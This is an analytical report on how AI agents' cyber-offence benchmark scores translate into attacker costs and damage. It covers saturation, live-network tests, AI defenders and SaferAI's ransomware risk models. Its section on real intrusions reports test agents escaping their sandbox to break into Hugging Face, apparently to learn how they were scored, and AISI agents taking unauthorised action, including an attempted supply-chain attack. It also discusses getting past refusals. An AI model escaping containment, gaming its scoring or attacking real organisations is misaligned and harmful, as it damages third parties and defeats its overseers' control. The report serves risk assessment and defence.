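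Attackers can also improve the agent itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to get more hacking ability out of some models than testers had measured before release. Wei and colleagues at Princeton found that a little extra spending substantially raised an agent's measured success. David Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. That is a company's account of its own product, but a well-funded criminal group could also combine an agent with skilled people.

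Refusals can make a model look weaker than it is, as they did in Sol's Cybench score. Zero Energy errs in the opposite direction because AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled. An attacker using the public version of Astra would have to get past its refusals, and OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests. That obstacle may not last, because Haigh expects open models, which attackers can run without a provider's monitoring, to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Haigh bases this on AISI's reporting, which suggests that open models lag the best models by four to six months. Estimates of attacker cost therefore need to specify a date as well as a model.

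Finally, attackers choose their targets. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The cost of breaking into a hardened range therefore overestimates the cost to a criminal with no particular victim in mind, even if it underestimates the cost of attacking a well-defended bank.

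AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do, since they might do better with a better scaffold, more tokens or a human partner. But the results don't set a minimum for how often real attacks succeed. According to Mathur, AISI says an attacker would still have to get in and then avoid or outpace any defenders. Haigh likewise warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

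### Saturated tests and leaked answers

Once a benchmark is saturated, it no longer shows how difficult a task a model can complete. Axios quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Slater considered the public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025.

Saturation is a particular problem when estimating whole intrusions, because small differences near 100% compound over many steps. A model that solves all 40 tasks in a benchmark could still have a true success rate as low as 92.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over ten steps of similar difficulty, a model with that rate would have a 47% chance of finishing without a failure. Real steps may also be harder than the benchmark's tasks, and a perfect score doesn't show how hard a task must be before the model starts to fail. Applying a standard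 discount to the score would not recover this information.

Leaked answers can also inflate scores. If a model's training data include the solution to a task, it may remember the answer instead of working it out. Irregular notes that the published Cybench scores of some older models had to be lowered for this reason. An agent with web access can also look up a solution during the test. *CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark built on live competitions, calls the first problem contamination and the second cheating.

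Leaked solutions can have a large effect on scores. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites CTFusion's finding that agents solved 14.4% of an older, reused set of tasks but only 6.3% of live competition tasks. At the same cost per attempt, each success on the live tasks would cost 2.3 times as much. The live tasks may have been harder, though, so the whole difference can't be attributed to leaks. In another comparison, web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its answers came from public solutions.

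Whether those answers should count depends on the attack. Someone exploiting a published flaw can look up how others did it, and human CTF players also search the web for related techniques. For such an attack, a test without web access, such as AISI's run of Zero Energy, could underestimate the agent. But if the attacker needs a flaw that nobody has published, success based on a public solution can't be used to estimate the attacker's costs. Leaks usually raise the score, but it can still be unclear whether the resulting estimate of attacker cost is too high or too low.

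Testers can do more about leaks than adjust the total score. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* argues for examining the record of each run, because an average can't show which successes the agent earned. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses vulnerabilities for which researchers attest that no specific solution was public. Private tasks like Irregular's also reduce the risk of leaks. An estimator should give more weight to scores from tests like these and treat a high score on an old public benchmark as weak evidence, rather than reduce it by a fixed percentage.

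### Separate corrections for access, detection and wasted effort

Where a test result is informative, an estimator can correct it for the sandbox gap one part at a time. Let *R* be the cost per success in the test and *A* the cost of access to one target. Let *w* be a multiplier for wasted effort, such as false leads, dead ends and human checking, and let *v* be the chance that the attacker reaches his goal before a defender stops him. The cost per real success is then roughly

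(*A* + *w* × *R*) / *v*.

This slightly overstates the cost, because an attacker who gets caught early doesn't pay for a full run.

If *R* is GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 on Zero Energy, access costs $1,500, the wasted-effort multiplier is 2.5 and the chance of escaping detection is 50%, each success costs $3,840. The table shows how that cost changes when one correction varies and the other two stay at these middle values. The three middle values and the ranges in the table are illustrative, not measured.

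| Correction | Range, from favourable to unfavourable for the attacker | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Access, *A* | $500 to $5,000 | $1,840 to $10,840 |
| Detection, *v* | 90% to 20% | $2,133 to $9,600 |
| Wasted effort, *w* | 1.5 to 5 | $3,504 to $4,680 |

The cost is $836 if all three corrections are at their favourable ends and $29,200 if all three are at their unfavourable ends, a 35-fold range. With these inputs, better evidence about access or detection would narrow the estimate far more than better evidence about wasted effort. All three corrections are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless they are linked. They sometimes are, because a company that leaves logins exposed probably doesn't watch its network closely either.

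A single discount would hide the three separate corrections and could give the wrong estimate for the next model. The middle estimate of $3,840 is about 23 times the benchmark cost. Multiplying GPT-6 Astra's $429 by 23 gives almost $9,900, but the formula with the same three corrections gives $5,145, because the price of access doesn't rise with the cost of running the model. If GPT-6 Astra's slower runs also made it easier to catch, the estimator could lower *v* and leave the other two corrections unchanged.

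The formula can also allow for attackers who get more out of a model than the testers did. If a better scaffold would halve the cost of a run, *w* can go below 1. This changes the estimate little for a model that already succeeds every time, because access costs more than the tokens. A better scaffold could matter a great deal for a model that failed the test, such as GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, because the formula has no value for *R* until someone finds a set-up in which the model succeeds.

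For an attacker who wants one particular target, the estimator should report his spending and his chance of success separately, without dividing by *v*. In the middle case, he spends about $1,920 and has a 50% chance of success. Whether he can try again after getting caught depends on the defender, and the $1,920 doesn't account for possible arrest or retaliation.

Researchers can narrow each range with a different experiment. AISI plans to start agents both outside and inside Zero Energy, which would provide evidence about *A*. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a design that bears on *v*, in which an agent attacks the same simulated network with and without AI defenders. Changing only the starting point or only the defence would measure one part of the gap between competitions and real operations, even if the rest of the network remained artificial. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which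 reports on an agent that won several hacking competitions, is therefore too pessimistic about the separate parts when it claims that the gap will remain unmeasurable until better benchmarks exist.

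## What happens when AI agents meet live networks and active defenders?

Few researchers have tested AI agents on live networks or against active defenders. In the existing studies, the agents found real weaknesses cheaply. There is much less evidence on how often an agent could use such a weakness to cause damage before someone stopped it.

### Ten professionals and an agent on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten security professionals with several AI agents at finding weaknesses in the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, and the professionals and agents all started with an account with a student's permissions. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for about ten hours. The main agent was ARTEMIS, a scaffold built by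 the researchers in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and a separate module checks their findings.

The professionals submitted 71 reports, of which 69 were valid. One version of ARTEMIS, which combined several companies' models, submitted 11 reports, of which nine were valid. It came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, in a ranking that rewarded severe and technically difficult findings. A version that used only GPT-5 also submitted 11 reports, of which only six were valid, and ranked ahead of five of the professionals.

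The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour and the version that came second cost $59, compared with $60 for a professional. Lin and colleagues highlight the $18 figure.

The table converts these figures into a cost per valid finding over ten hours. The last column adds the cost of checking each report for half an hour at $60 an hour.

| Who did the work | Cost per hour | Reports | Valid | Cost per valid finding | With checking |
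|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | $59 | 11 | 9 | $66 | $102 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | $18 | 11 | 6 | $30 | $85 |
| Average professional | $60 | 7.1 | 6.9 | $87 | $118 |
| Either of the two professionals with the most findings | $60 | 13 | 13 | $46 | $76 |

Excluding the cost of checking findings, the GPT-5 version costs about a third as much per finding as the average professional. With that cost included, it costs 72% as much, and the two most productive professionals become the cheapest. One of those two had studied the network before the clock started, so that person's true cost was higher. The agents' costs include only the models, not the researcher who watched every run for safety. An attacker might skip this supervision but would still have to check which findings were real.

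Every professional found at least one critical weakness that gave control of a machine. At $60 an hour, finding one on this network cost at most about $600 in skilled labour. An agent can't save an attacker much more than that on discovery here, unless the attacker has no access to skilled people.

The study also shows that a benchmark can badly understate how much a scaffold helps on a live network. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler scaffold, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5's overall score was 2.7 times as high with ARTEMIS as with the simpler scaffold. ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of long work, which a single puzzle hardly requires. Someone who compared the two scaffolds only on Cybench would have seen no reason for an attacker to build ARTEMIS.

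None of this measures the cost of causing harm. Lin and colleagues told participants to avoid destructive actions and scored them on reported weaknesses, not on stolen data or stopped services. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed flagged actions they would normally have blocked, so the chance of getting caught was artificially close to zero. ARTEMIS also tended to report a weakness and move on, while the best professionals more often used it to get further into the network, as an intruder would have to.

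The agents' models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably find more weaknesses. When given hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed, ARTEMIS found each at least once. It had more trouble noticing these weaknesses than exploiting them.

### A cloud system with its alarms on

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (AISI, July 2026) describes a two-week exercise that AISI ran on a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the original. Agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers had not known about the underlying flaw and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

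This is better evidence than a cyber range provides that benchmark performance carries over to real systems, because nobody designed the system as a test. However, it only covers an attacker who has already got in. AISI's staff also had to build the automated test and judge its results. Tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000, while one engineer working for two weeks at $100 an hour would cost $8,000.

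Asking a model to review the platform's source code took the least preparation and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it needed the most labour because experienced engineers had to work out which reports mattered. Many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice. Letting an agent probe the running system took longer to set up but gave more conclusive results.

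A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other permissions. The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on the defender's alerting system, and an estimator can't work it out from the attacker's model alone. AISI does not report how quickly a person would have responded to the alerts, and that speed would determine whether an intruder had time to finish.

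AISI has since fixed the flaw. An attacker could have found it by spending the same few hundred pounds on computing, so the fix depended on the defender looking first and having staff free to make the repair.

### The price of going unnoticed

Detection reduces the number of successes an attacker can use. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tried to measure by how much, using 14 simulated tasks based on mistakes that agents had made in real bug-hunting work. An agent can solve each task carefully or in a way that exposes the agent or damages the target, and its instructions don't mention the difference. Three AI models read the record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had been careful.

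Across eight models and 771 runs, agents solved the task 68% of the time, but only 44% of runs both succeeded and were judged careful. Counting only careful successes raised the cost per success from $0.31 to $0.54 for GLM 5.2 (1.7 times as much) and from $1.12 to $2.05 for GPT-5.6 Sol (1.8 times). Trinity Large succeeded less often but was usually careful when it did, so its cost per success rose to only 1.2 times as much.

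The difference is less than a dollar on tasks this cheap. It would matter more in a real intrusion, where an attacker who is noticed also loses access. In the earlier example, where access costs $1,500 and computing and wasted effort cost $420, a ratio of 1.7 would add about $1,340 to the cost per success.

That transfer is speculative, because no defender was watching the StealthBench tasks. The judges were all models under test, and human experts have not checked their verdicts. The judges were unanimous on 88% of runs, but they could still be wrong about what a security team would notice. They also penalised damage that a criminal might not mind. The ratios are best read as evidence that a success rate overstates the number of useful successes, by an amount that differs between models.

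### Agents on both sides

A direct way to study defence is to have agents compete against each other. *Cybersecurity AI* reports 23 matches between two teams of agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4. Each team defended one machine and attacked the other team's identical machine. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3%.

Defenders' apparent advantage depends on counting patches that break the service or leave another way in, and such patches are of little use. Defenders patched a flaw and kept the service fully available in only 23.9% of cases. They did both and also kept the attacker out in 15.2% of all cases. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

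The match records give another reason not to treat patching as defence, since they show no sign that it made break-ins rarer. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines on which the defender had patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 on which it had patched nothing (24%). Some patches probably came too late or fixed the wrong flaw, and a flaw that is easy to patch may also be easy to exploit.

The results also don't show that attack and defence are equally hard. With only 46 team results, the attackers' true success rate could be anywhere from 14 percentage points below the defenders' rate of patching without disruption to 22 points above it. The matches lasted 15 minutes, which left little time for a longer attack. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Two of the seven researchers, including the lead author, work for Alias Robotics, which builds the agent they tested.

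Alias Robotics also worked on *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with a company that supplies training networks. These tests used stronger models and whole simulated networks, and AI defenders did much better. In two of the open-source scenarios, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacking agent captured every flag without a defender and none against the most effective defence. In a military-style scenario, defence reduced the number of machines it took over from all 16 to none.

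A simulated company was harder to protect. The defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. If the cost of a run rises with its length, the attacker paid about three times as much to compromise roughly half as many machines. A smaller defending model, which a company could run on its own equipment, noticed the attacker ten times as fast but then made serious mistakes, including locking itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. At least for this defender, detection alone did not raise the attacker's cost.

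The comparison counts flags and compromised machines, not whether employees could still do their work. In one of the defensive set-ups, one agent had full control of every machine on the network. A hospital or grid operator would hesitate to grant that control, since a wrong change could stop the service the agent was meant to protect. In the contest, more than half of the successful patches caused some loss of availability, which suggests that this danger is real.

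Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (*BlueSTAR*, 2026) deal with this risk by limiting what the language model decides. Fixed rules contain familiar threats quickly, and the model handles cases that need more context. They tested the system against seven attack chains on two ranges that joined office and industrial networks, and report successful defence against stolen logins, repeated break-ins and attacks on physical processes. Seven chains are too few to estimate how often such a system would fail, but the test covers OT, which most evidence on AI attackers leaves out.

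Independent tests with active defenders have been slow to appear. AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response when it published its first Mythos Preview results in April 2026. It concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" after someone had given it access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In July, AISI wrote that its ranges still lacked active defenders, and the later Zero Energy range had none either. The best figures on how active defenders affect an attacker's success rate therefore come from companies that sell agents or ranges.

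### What more money buys a defender

Letting an agent run for longer often improves an attacker's chance of success. Kassianik and colleagues also tested whether it helps defenders. They gave agents 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public exercise in which analysts search a simulated company's records to reconstruct a website defacement and a ransomware attack. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that monitors an organisation's systems.

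Spending more did not reliably raise scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% of the points and cost $28.80, or about 31 cents per attempt at a question, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 77.8% and cost $71.82. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues think the extra money often goes to more searches after the agent has missed the important record.

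The doubled cap is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the run with the higher cap cost less in total ($39.29) than the run with the lower cap ($43.50). A fairer measure is how much a model gained, within a single run, from spending more than $0.80 per question. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained nothing on these defensive questions, compared with 10.3 points on Cybench, and Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 points, compared with 18.8. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 6.9 points on the defensive questions and only 2.6 on Cybench.

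Some models could also answer much of the exercise from memory. Without the records, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 18.4% without the records and 92.1% with them, so its high score is better evidence that an AI can investigate an intrusion.

If investigation really costs cents, it may affect attackers mainly by letting defenders investigate more alerts. A security team that can't afford to have a person look at every minor alert could have an agent do it, which would raise the chance that an attacker loses the target after a failed attempt. In the earlier detection model, raising that chance from 10% to 50% cut the share of targets won by an agent with an 80% success rate from 78% to 31%. The exercise doesn't test this directly, because its questions are about an attack that has already happened and many of them include the answers to earlier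 ones. A real analyst must first decide which of thousands of alerts deserves attention.

Defenders also have reason to doubt benchmark scores. *When AI leaves the lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's account of the British government's work with advanced models, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

### Real intrusions

Real attacks involve the defences and distractions that tests leave out, but the number of failed attempts is unknown. They can therefore show that an agent can break into an organisation, but not how often it would succeed or what each success would cost.

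In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic did not name the victims or say much about their defences, but it reported that the attackers relied mostly on publicly available security tools. That suggests the successful break-ins did not depend on rare, expensive exploits.

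Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. This estimate describes the model's share of the work, not the hours people would have needed for it, so labour costs did not necessarily fall by the same percentage. People still chose the targets, approved the most important steps and checked the model's output, and this work may require the most expensive staff.

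The campaign is better evidence that AI lets attackers do more than that it lets them do something new. A state-sponsored group could already break into companies, and AI probably let the same number of people attack more of them at once. Using Anthropic's service also gave the group a new way to get caught, and Anthropic did notice the activity and close the accounts.

The clearest case of agents breaking into a real company without human direction was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym. According to Dawson and Wood, the agents left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the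 attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The agents found and used an unknown flaw on a real network, so high scores on exploitation tasks carry over to live networks at least sometimes. But the success took 700 agents. If each had used as much computing as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which cost $168, the total would be about $118,000. That is within an OC3 budget but far beyond an individual attacker's.

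OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage date the attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face's staff turned to commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but Dawson and Wood report that the models' safety restrictions blocked them at first. Refusals hinder defenders as well as attackers, and defenders have less time to find another model in an emergency.

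AISI had its own incident later that month, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an investigation into why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they trust.

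In both accidents, the testers had put the agents in the network where they started and paid for the computing. In AISI's case, the testers had also removed some of the restrictions that a customer would face. An outside attacker would have to find a way into the network, pay for the computing and deal with those restrictions, so neither case shows the full cost of an attack.

The accidents suggest a risk for attackers who use such agents. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If a criminal's agent goes after organisations he never chose, more victims may report him and more investigators will be looking for him, whether or not the agent completes the job he gave it.

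## How are scores turned into numbers of attacks and amounts of damage?

An attack for profit pays, on average, when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost of the attempt. If *p* is the chance of success, *V* the payoff and *c* the cost, the condition is

*p* × *V* > *c*.

When AI lowers *c*, people for whom the attack was unprofitable may take it up, and existing attackers may make more attempts or move to larger targets. An attempt with a 1% chance of a $1 million ransom is worth $10,000, so a criminal will not make it if it costs $20,000 but will if it costs $5,000.

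In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the income from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They assume that without AI, a ten-person gang attacks about 200 small firms a year and 6.4% of the attacks succeed. About 30% of those victims pay, at an average of $550,000 each, so a successful attack brings in $165,000 on average and an attempt brings in $10,560. The group that supplies the ransomware takes about 20%, which leaves the gang roughly $8,450 per attempt.

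If each member works 2,000 hours a year, an attempt takes 100 hours of labour. At $15 an hour, which matches the $30,000 salary that Murray and colleagues assume for a Russian security professional, the labour costs $1,500 and the attack is very profitable. At $100 an hour, the labour costs $10,000 and the gang loses money. An AI agent that halved the hours would make the attack profitable at either wage, so it could attract people who have better-paid legal work.

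The existing gang would gain much more from extra attempts than from lower wages. Halving the labour on 200 attempts would save it $150,000 a year at $15 an hour. Using the freed hours for another 200 attempts would bring in about $1.7 million, if there are enough victims and the success rate holds.

States that sabotage infrastructure have other reasons to attack or hold back. In Murray and colleagues' electricity scenarios, the attacker wants to be able to cut power during a future crisis, causing enough damage to shake public confidence but not enough to provoke full retaliation. Cheaper computing might let a state gain access to more utilities in advance, but it does not reduce the danger of retaliation, and the number of blackouts would still depend on whether the state had a reason to cause one.

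### When expert attackers are no longer scarce

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations rely on "attacker scarcity" without realising it. Expert attackers are few, so they choose valuable targets. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces one, however weak its defences. If AI makes the expert's part of the work cheap, such companies become worth attacking, and larger ones face more attempts on more of their systems. AI can have this effect by speeding up the steps that used to wait for a specialist, even if it doesn't carry out the whole attack.

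AI also helps defenders, but Irregular expects them to gain less, because an attacker can pick the weakest point while a defender has to investigate every alert. Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in companies taking this threat seriously. Its article does not estimate how many more attacks to expect.

Factors other than skill also limit the number of attackers. Some of the security experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted thought that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation was getting accepted. The LockBit group asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an unknown gang may struggle to make credible threats. Other experts replied that newcomers could reuse old ransomware code and work alone, particularly where law enforcement is weak. The case for more attempts per gang was simpler because technical work takes up most of a gang's time,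 but some experts doubted that gangs would want the extra attention.

### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues' study, led by the research organisation SaferAI, tries to put numbers on these effects. One of its co-authors works at Irregular.

The researchers first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They kept nine combinations, from an amateur's invoice fraud (OC1) to a leading state's theft of weapons designs (OC5), and dropped those that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. The models therefore can't show whether AI makes such attacks possible. Including them would not have solved the problem, because the number of past attacks would be close to zero, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift would still give a result close to zero.

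In the second step, they write the yearly damage in each scenario as a product of four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They split the chance of success into the ATT&CK stages that the attack cannot do without. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on stand for success at each stage, then

*P*(success) = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × *P*(*s*₃ | *s*₂) × …

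where *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) is the chance of getting through the second stage for an attacker who has got through the first. Conditional chances avoid the mistake of treating the stages as independent, which would have badly underestimated the share of complete intrusions in RangeFactory. But the experts have to supply them, and one figure must cover every use of a stage. An intruder may move between machines a dozen times in one attack, and the expert has to combine all of those moves in his head.

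Attacker cost is not among the four factors, so a fall in the cost per success changes the result only if an expert thinks it will lead to more attackers or more attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that its method puts more weight on likelihood than Google DeepMind's bottleneck method does, because likelihood may be easier to apply to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

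The third step is a baseline without useful AI. For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues estimate that there are ten gangs of the kind described above, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery:

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Only about a fifth of the loss reaches the attackers. The rest is the cost of recovery, which averages $650,000 per attack.

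Fourth, the researchers choose measurable signs of AI ability. They considered more than 20 benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench, partly because the best models were still well short of a perfect score on either. They linked each factor to one of the two. They used BountyBench, which contains real software flaws, for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the early stages of the intrusion. They used Cybench for movement between machines, the encryption of files and the size of the damage.

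The fifth step is to ask experts what a given score would mean for each factor. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts for such a study, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts imagined a gang with an AI system that could solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates per round.

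Because this takes so much work, the human experts covered only ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different security specialists, and one human expert then looked for implausible answers.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for yearly damage. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly damage. Drawing all the values from the same expert matters because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect each to succeed more often.

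### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Expected damage was much higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks, a level Murray and colleagues call saturation. AI helped most with the attack stages of getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though this varied a lot between scenarios.

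The table shows some of the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against small firms. The figures in brackets give the range that contains 90% of the samples.

| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of moving between machines | 65% | 70% (45 to 86%) | 71% (46 to 89%) |
| Chance of locking the files and blocking recovery | 80% | 82% (69 to 93%) | 84% (69 to 95%) |
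| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% (12 to 63%) | 30% (12 to 62%) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 ($279,000 to $1.84 million) | $761,000 ($381,000 to $1.53 million) |

The simulated experts thought that AI would probably bring in more gangs, but every range in the table includes the baseline value, so their estimates are also compatible with no new gangs.

For the same scenario, human experts predicted a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the simulated experts put the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack each at 46% of the human figure, their total would be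 about a tenth of the human one.

The human average also depends heavily on extreme outcomes. It lies above the middle half of the distribution, so at least three quarters of the samples were below it. An average this high can still be right, because rare disasters can account for much of the expected damage from cyberattacks, but a few pessimistic answers can move it a long way.

Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparing options, such as which stage of an attack to defend first.

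### Small and large utilities

Two of the scenarios compare attacks on a small and a large electricity company, to see whether AI leads attackers to choose bigger targets. Both involve a capable state (OC4) that moves from the office network to the control systems. The appendix describes the situation before AI.

| | Small utility | Large utility |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 500,000 | 7 to 9 million |
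| Yearly revenue | $1 to $2 billion | $20 to $25 billion |
| Defences | Compliant on paper but vulnerable in practice | Stronger but uneven |
| Customers who lose power | Tens of thousands | About 1 million |

As AI improved, the number of attackers targeting large utilities rose relative to the number targeting small ones, especially between late-2025 AI and saturation. But the number of successful attacks per year rose less for large utilities than for small ones. Both can be true if AI draws attackers to large utilities faster than it helps them succeed there. The security team at a large utility would then have more intrusions to deal with, while small utilities would suffer most of the additional successful attacks.

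This evidence is weak because it comes entirely from simulated experts. In explaining their estimates for the large utility, they consistently said that AI could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits. That may have been reasonable in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded every time on Irregular's exploitation tasks. For that part of the attack, the saturation estimates are probably now the better guide.

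The paired ransomware scenarios gave little sign that attackers would move to bigger targets. With better AI, more gangs attacked small firms, but the number attacking large companies hardly changed.

### Problems with the inputs

With late-2025 AI, expected damage fell below the baseline for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware against large companies. Both results are hard to believe. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead and hinder their users, but an attacker who finds that a tool makes the work harder can stop using it, so a lasting fall is unlikely.

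Murray and colleagues give a second reason, which is an artefact of the method. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges. The distribution that the researchers use for quantities has a mean of

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose a cost is most likely $650,000 but could be anywhere from $300,000 to $1.5 million. Its mean is $733,000. If an expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between $500,000 and $800,000, the mean drops to $650,000, or by 11%. If the same thing happens to three factors, the expected damage falls by 30%, although nobody has changed a best guess.

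Converting benchmark scores into model inputs is also rough. Each factor depends on the hardest task the AI can solve, on the assumption that it can solve all the easier ones too, but real agents solve some hard tasks while failing easier ones. The best BountyBench agent at the time had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than 113. That run was the first 14 tasks, so the model treats this agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, 12 of which it had missed, and unable to find the three hard ones it had found.

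Both benchmark inputs are now out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% put late-2025 AI at the fifth of ten difficulty levels that the researchers took from Cybench. By the same conversion, GPT-5.5's 94.1% would put it at the ninth, leaving almost no room to measure further progress. BountyBench has more room, but there are few recent scores. This shortage is the more serious problem, because BountyBench scores are used to estimate the number of attackers and attempts, and the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with them than with Cybench scores.

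The baseline also has problems, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often don't report attacks. Sources disagree even about ransoms, which are easier to count. Chainalysis and the incident-response company Coveware report that about 30% of victims pay, while a survey by the security company Sophos found at least 56%. Murray and colleagues checked their baseline by scaling it up to all ransomware gangs, which gave about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with the $813 million Chainalysis counted in 2024.

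This check supports the product of the factors but not each factor separately. If each gang made 640 attempts a year and 2% succeeded, the total would be the same as with 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate. The success rate matters when estimating the effect of AI, because AI could raise a 2% rate up to 50-fold but a 6.4% rate at most about 16-fold.

The models also assume that defenders do not respond. Murray and colleagues justify this on the grounds that they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but they acknowledge that later versions should include defence. Another assumption is that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities, which overstates the damage if the system reliably refuses to help them.

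### Would it be better to ask about the total?

Critics of this approach doubt that multiplying many small estimates is better than showing experts a new AI system and asking how much damage it will cause. A fixed formula can miss the considerations that matter most. If attacks become very profitable, many more people may carry them out. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Experts who estimate the total can account for these responses. The critics also see little value in experts agreeing on the small questions, since the main disagreement may be about how to combine the answers.

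The ransomware figures support the first objection. At $100 an hour, the attack lost money because an attempt brought in $8,450 and cost $10,000. If AI doubled the success rate, an attempt would bring in about $16,900, and people who had stayed out would have a reason to start attacking. The number of attackers therefore depends on the chance of success. SaferAI's models account for this only to the extent that experts do when they estimate the number of attackers at each benchmark score.

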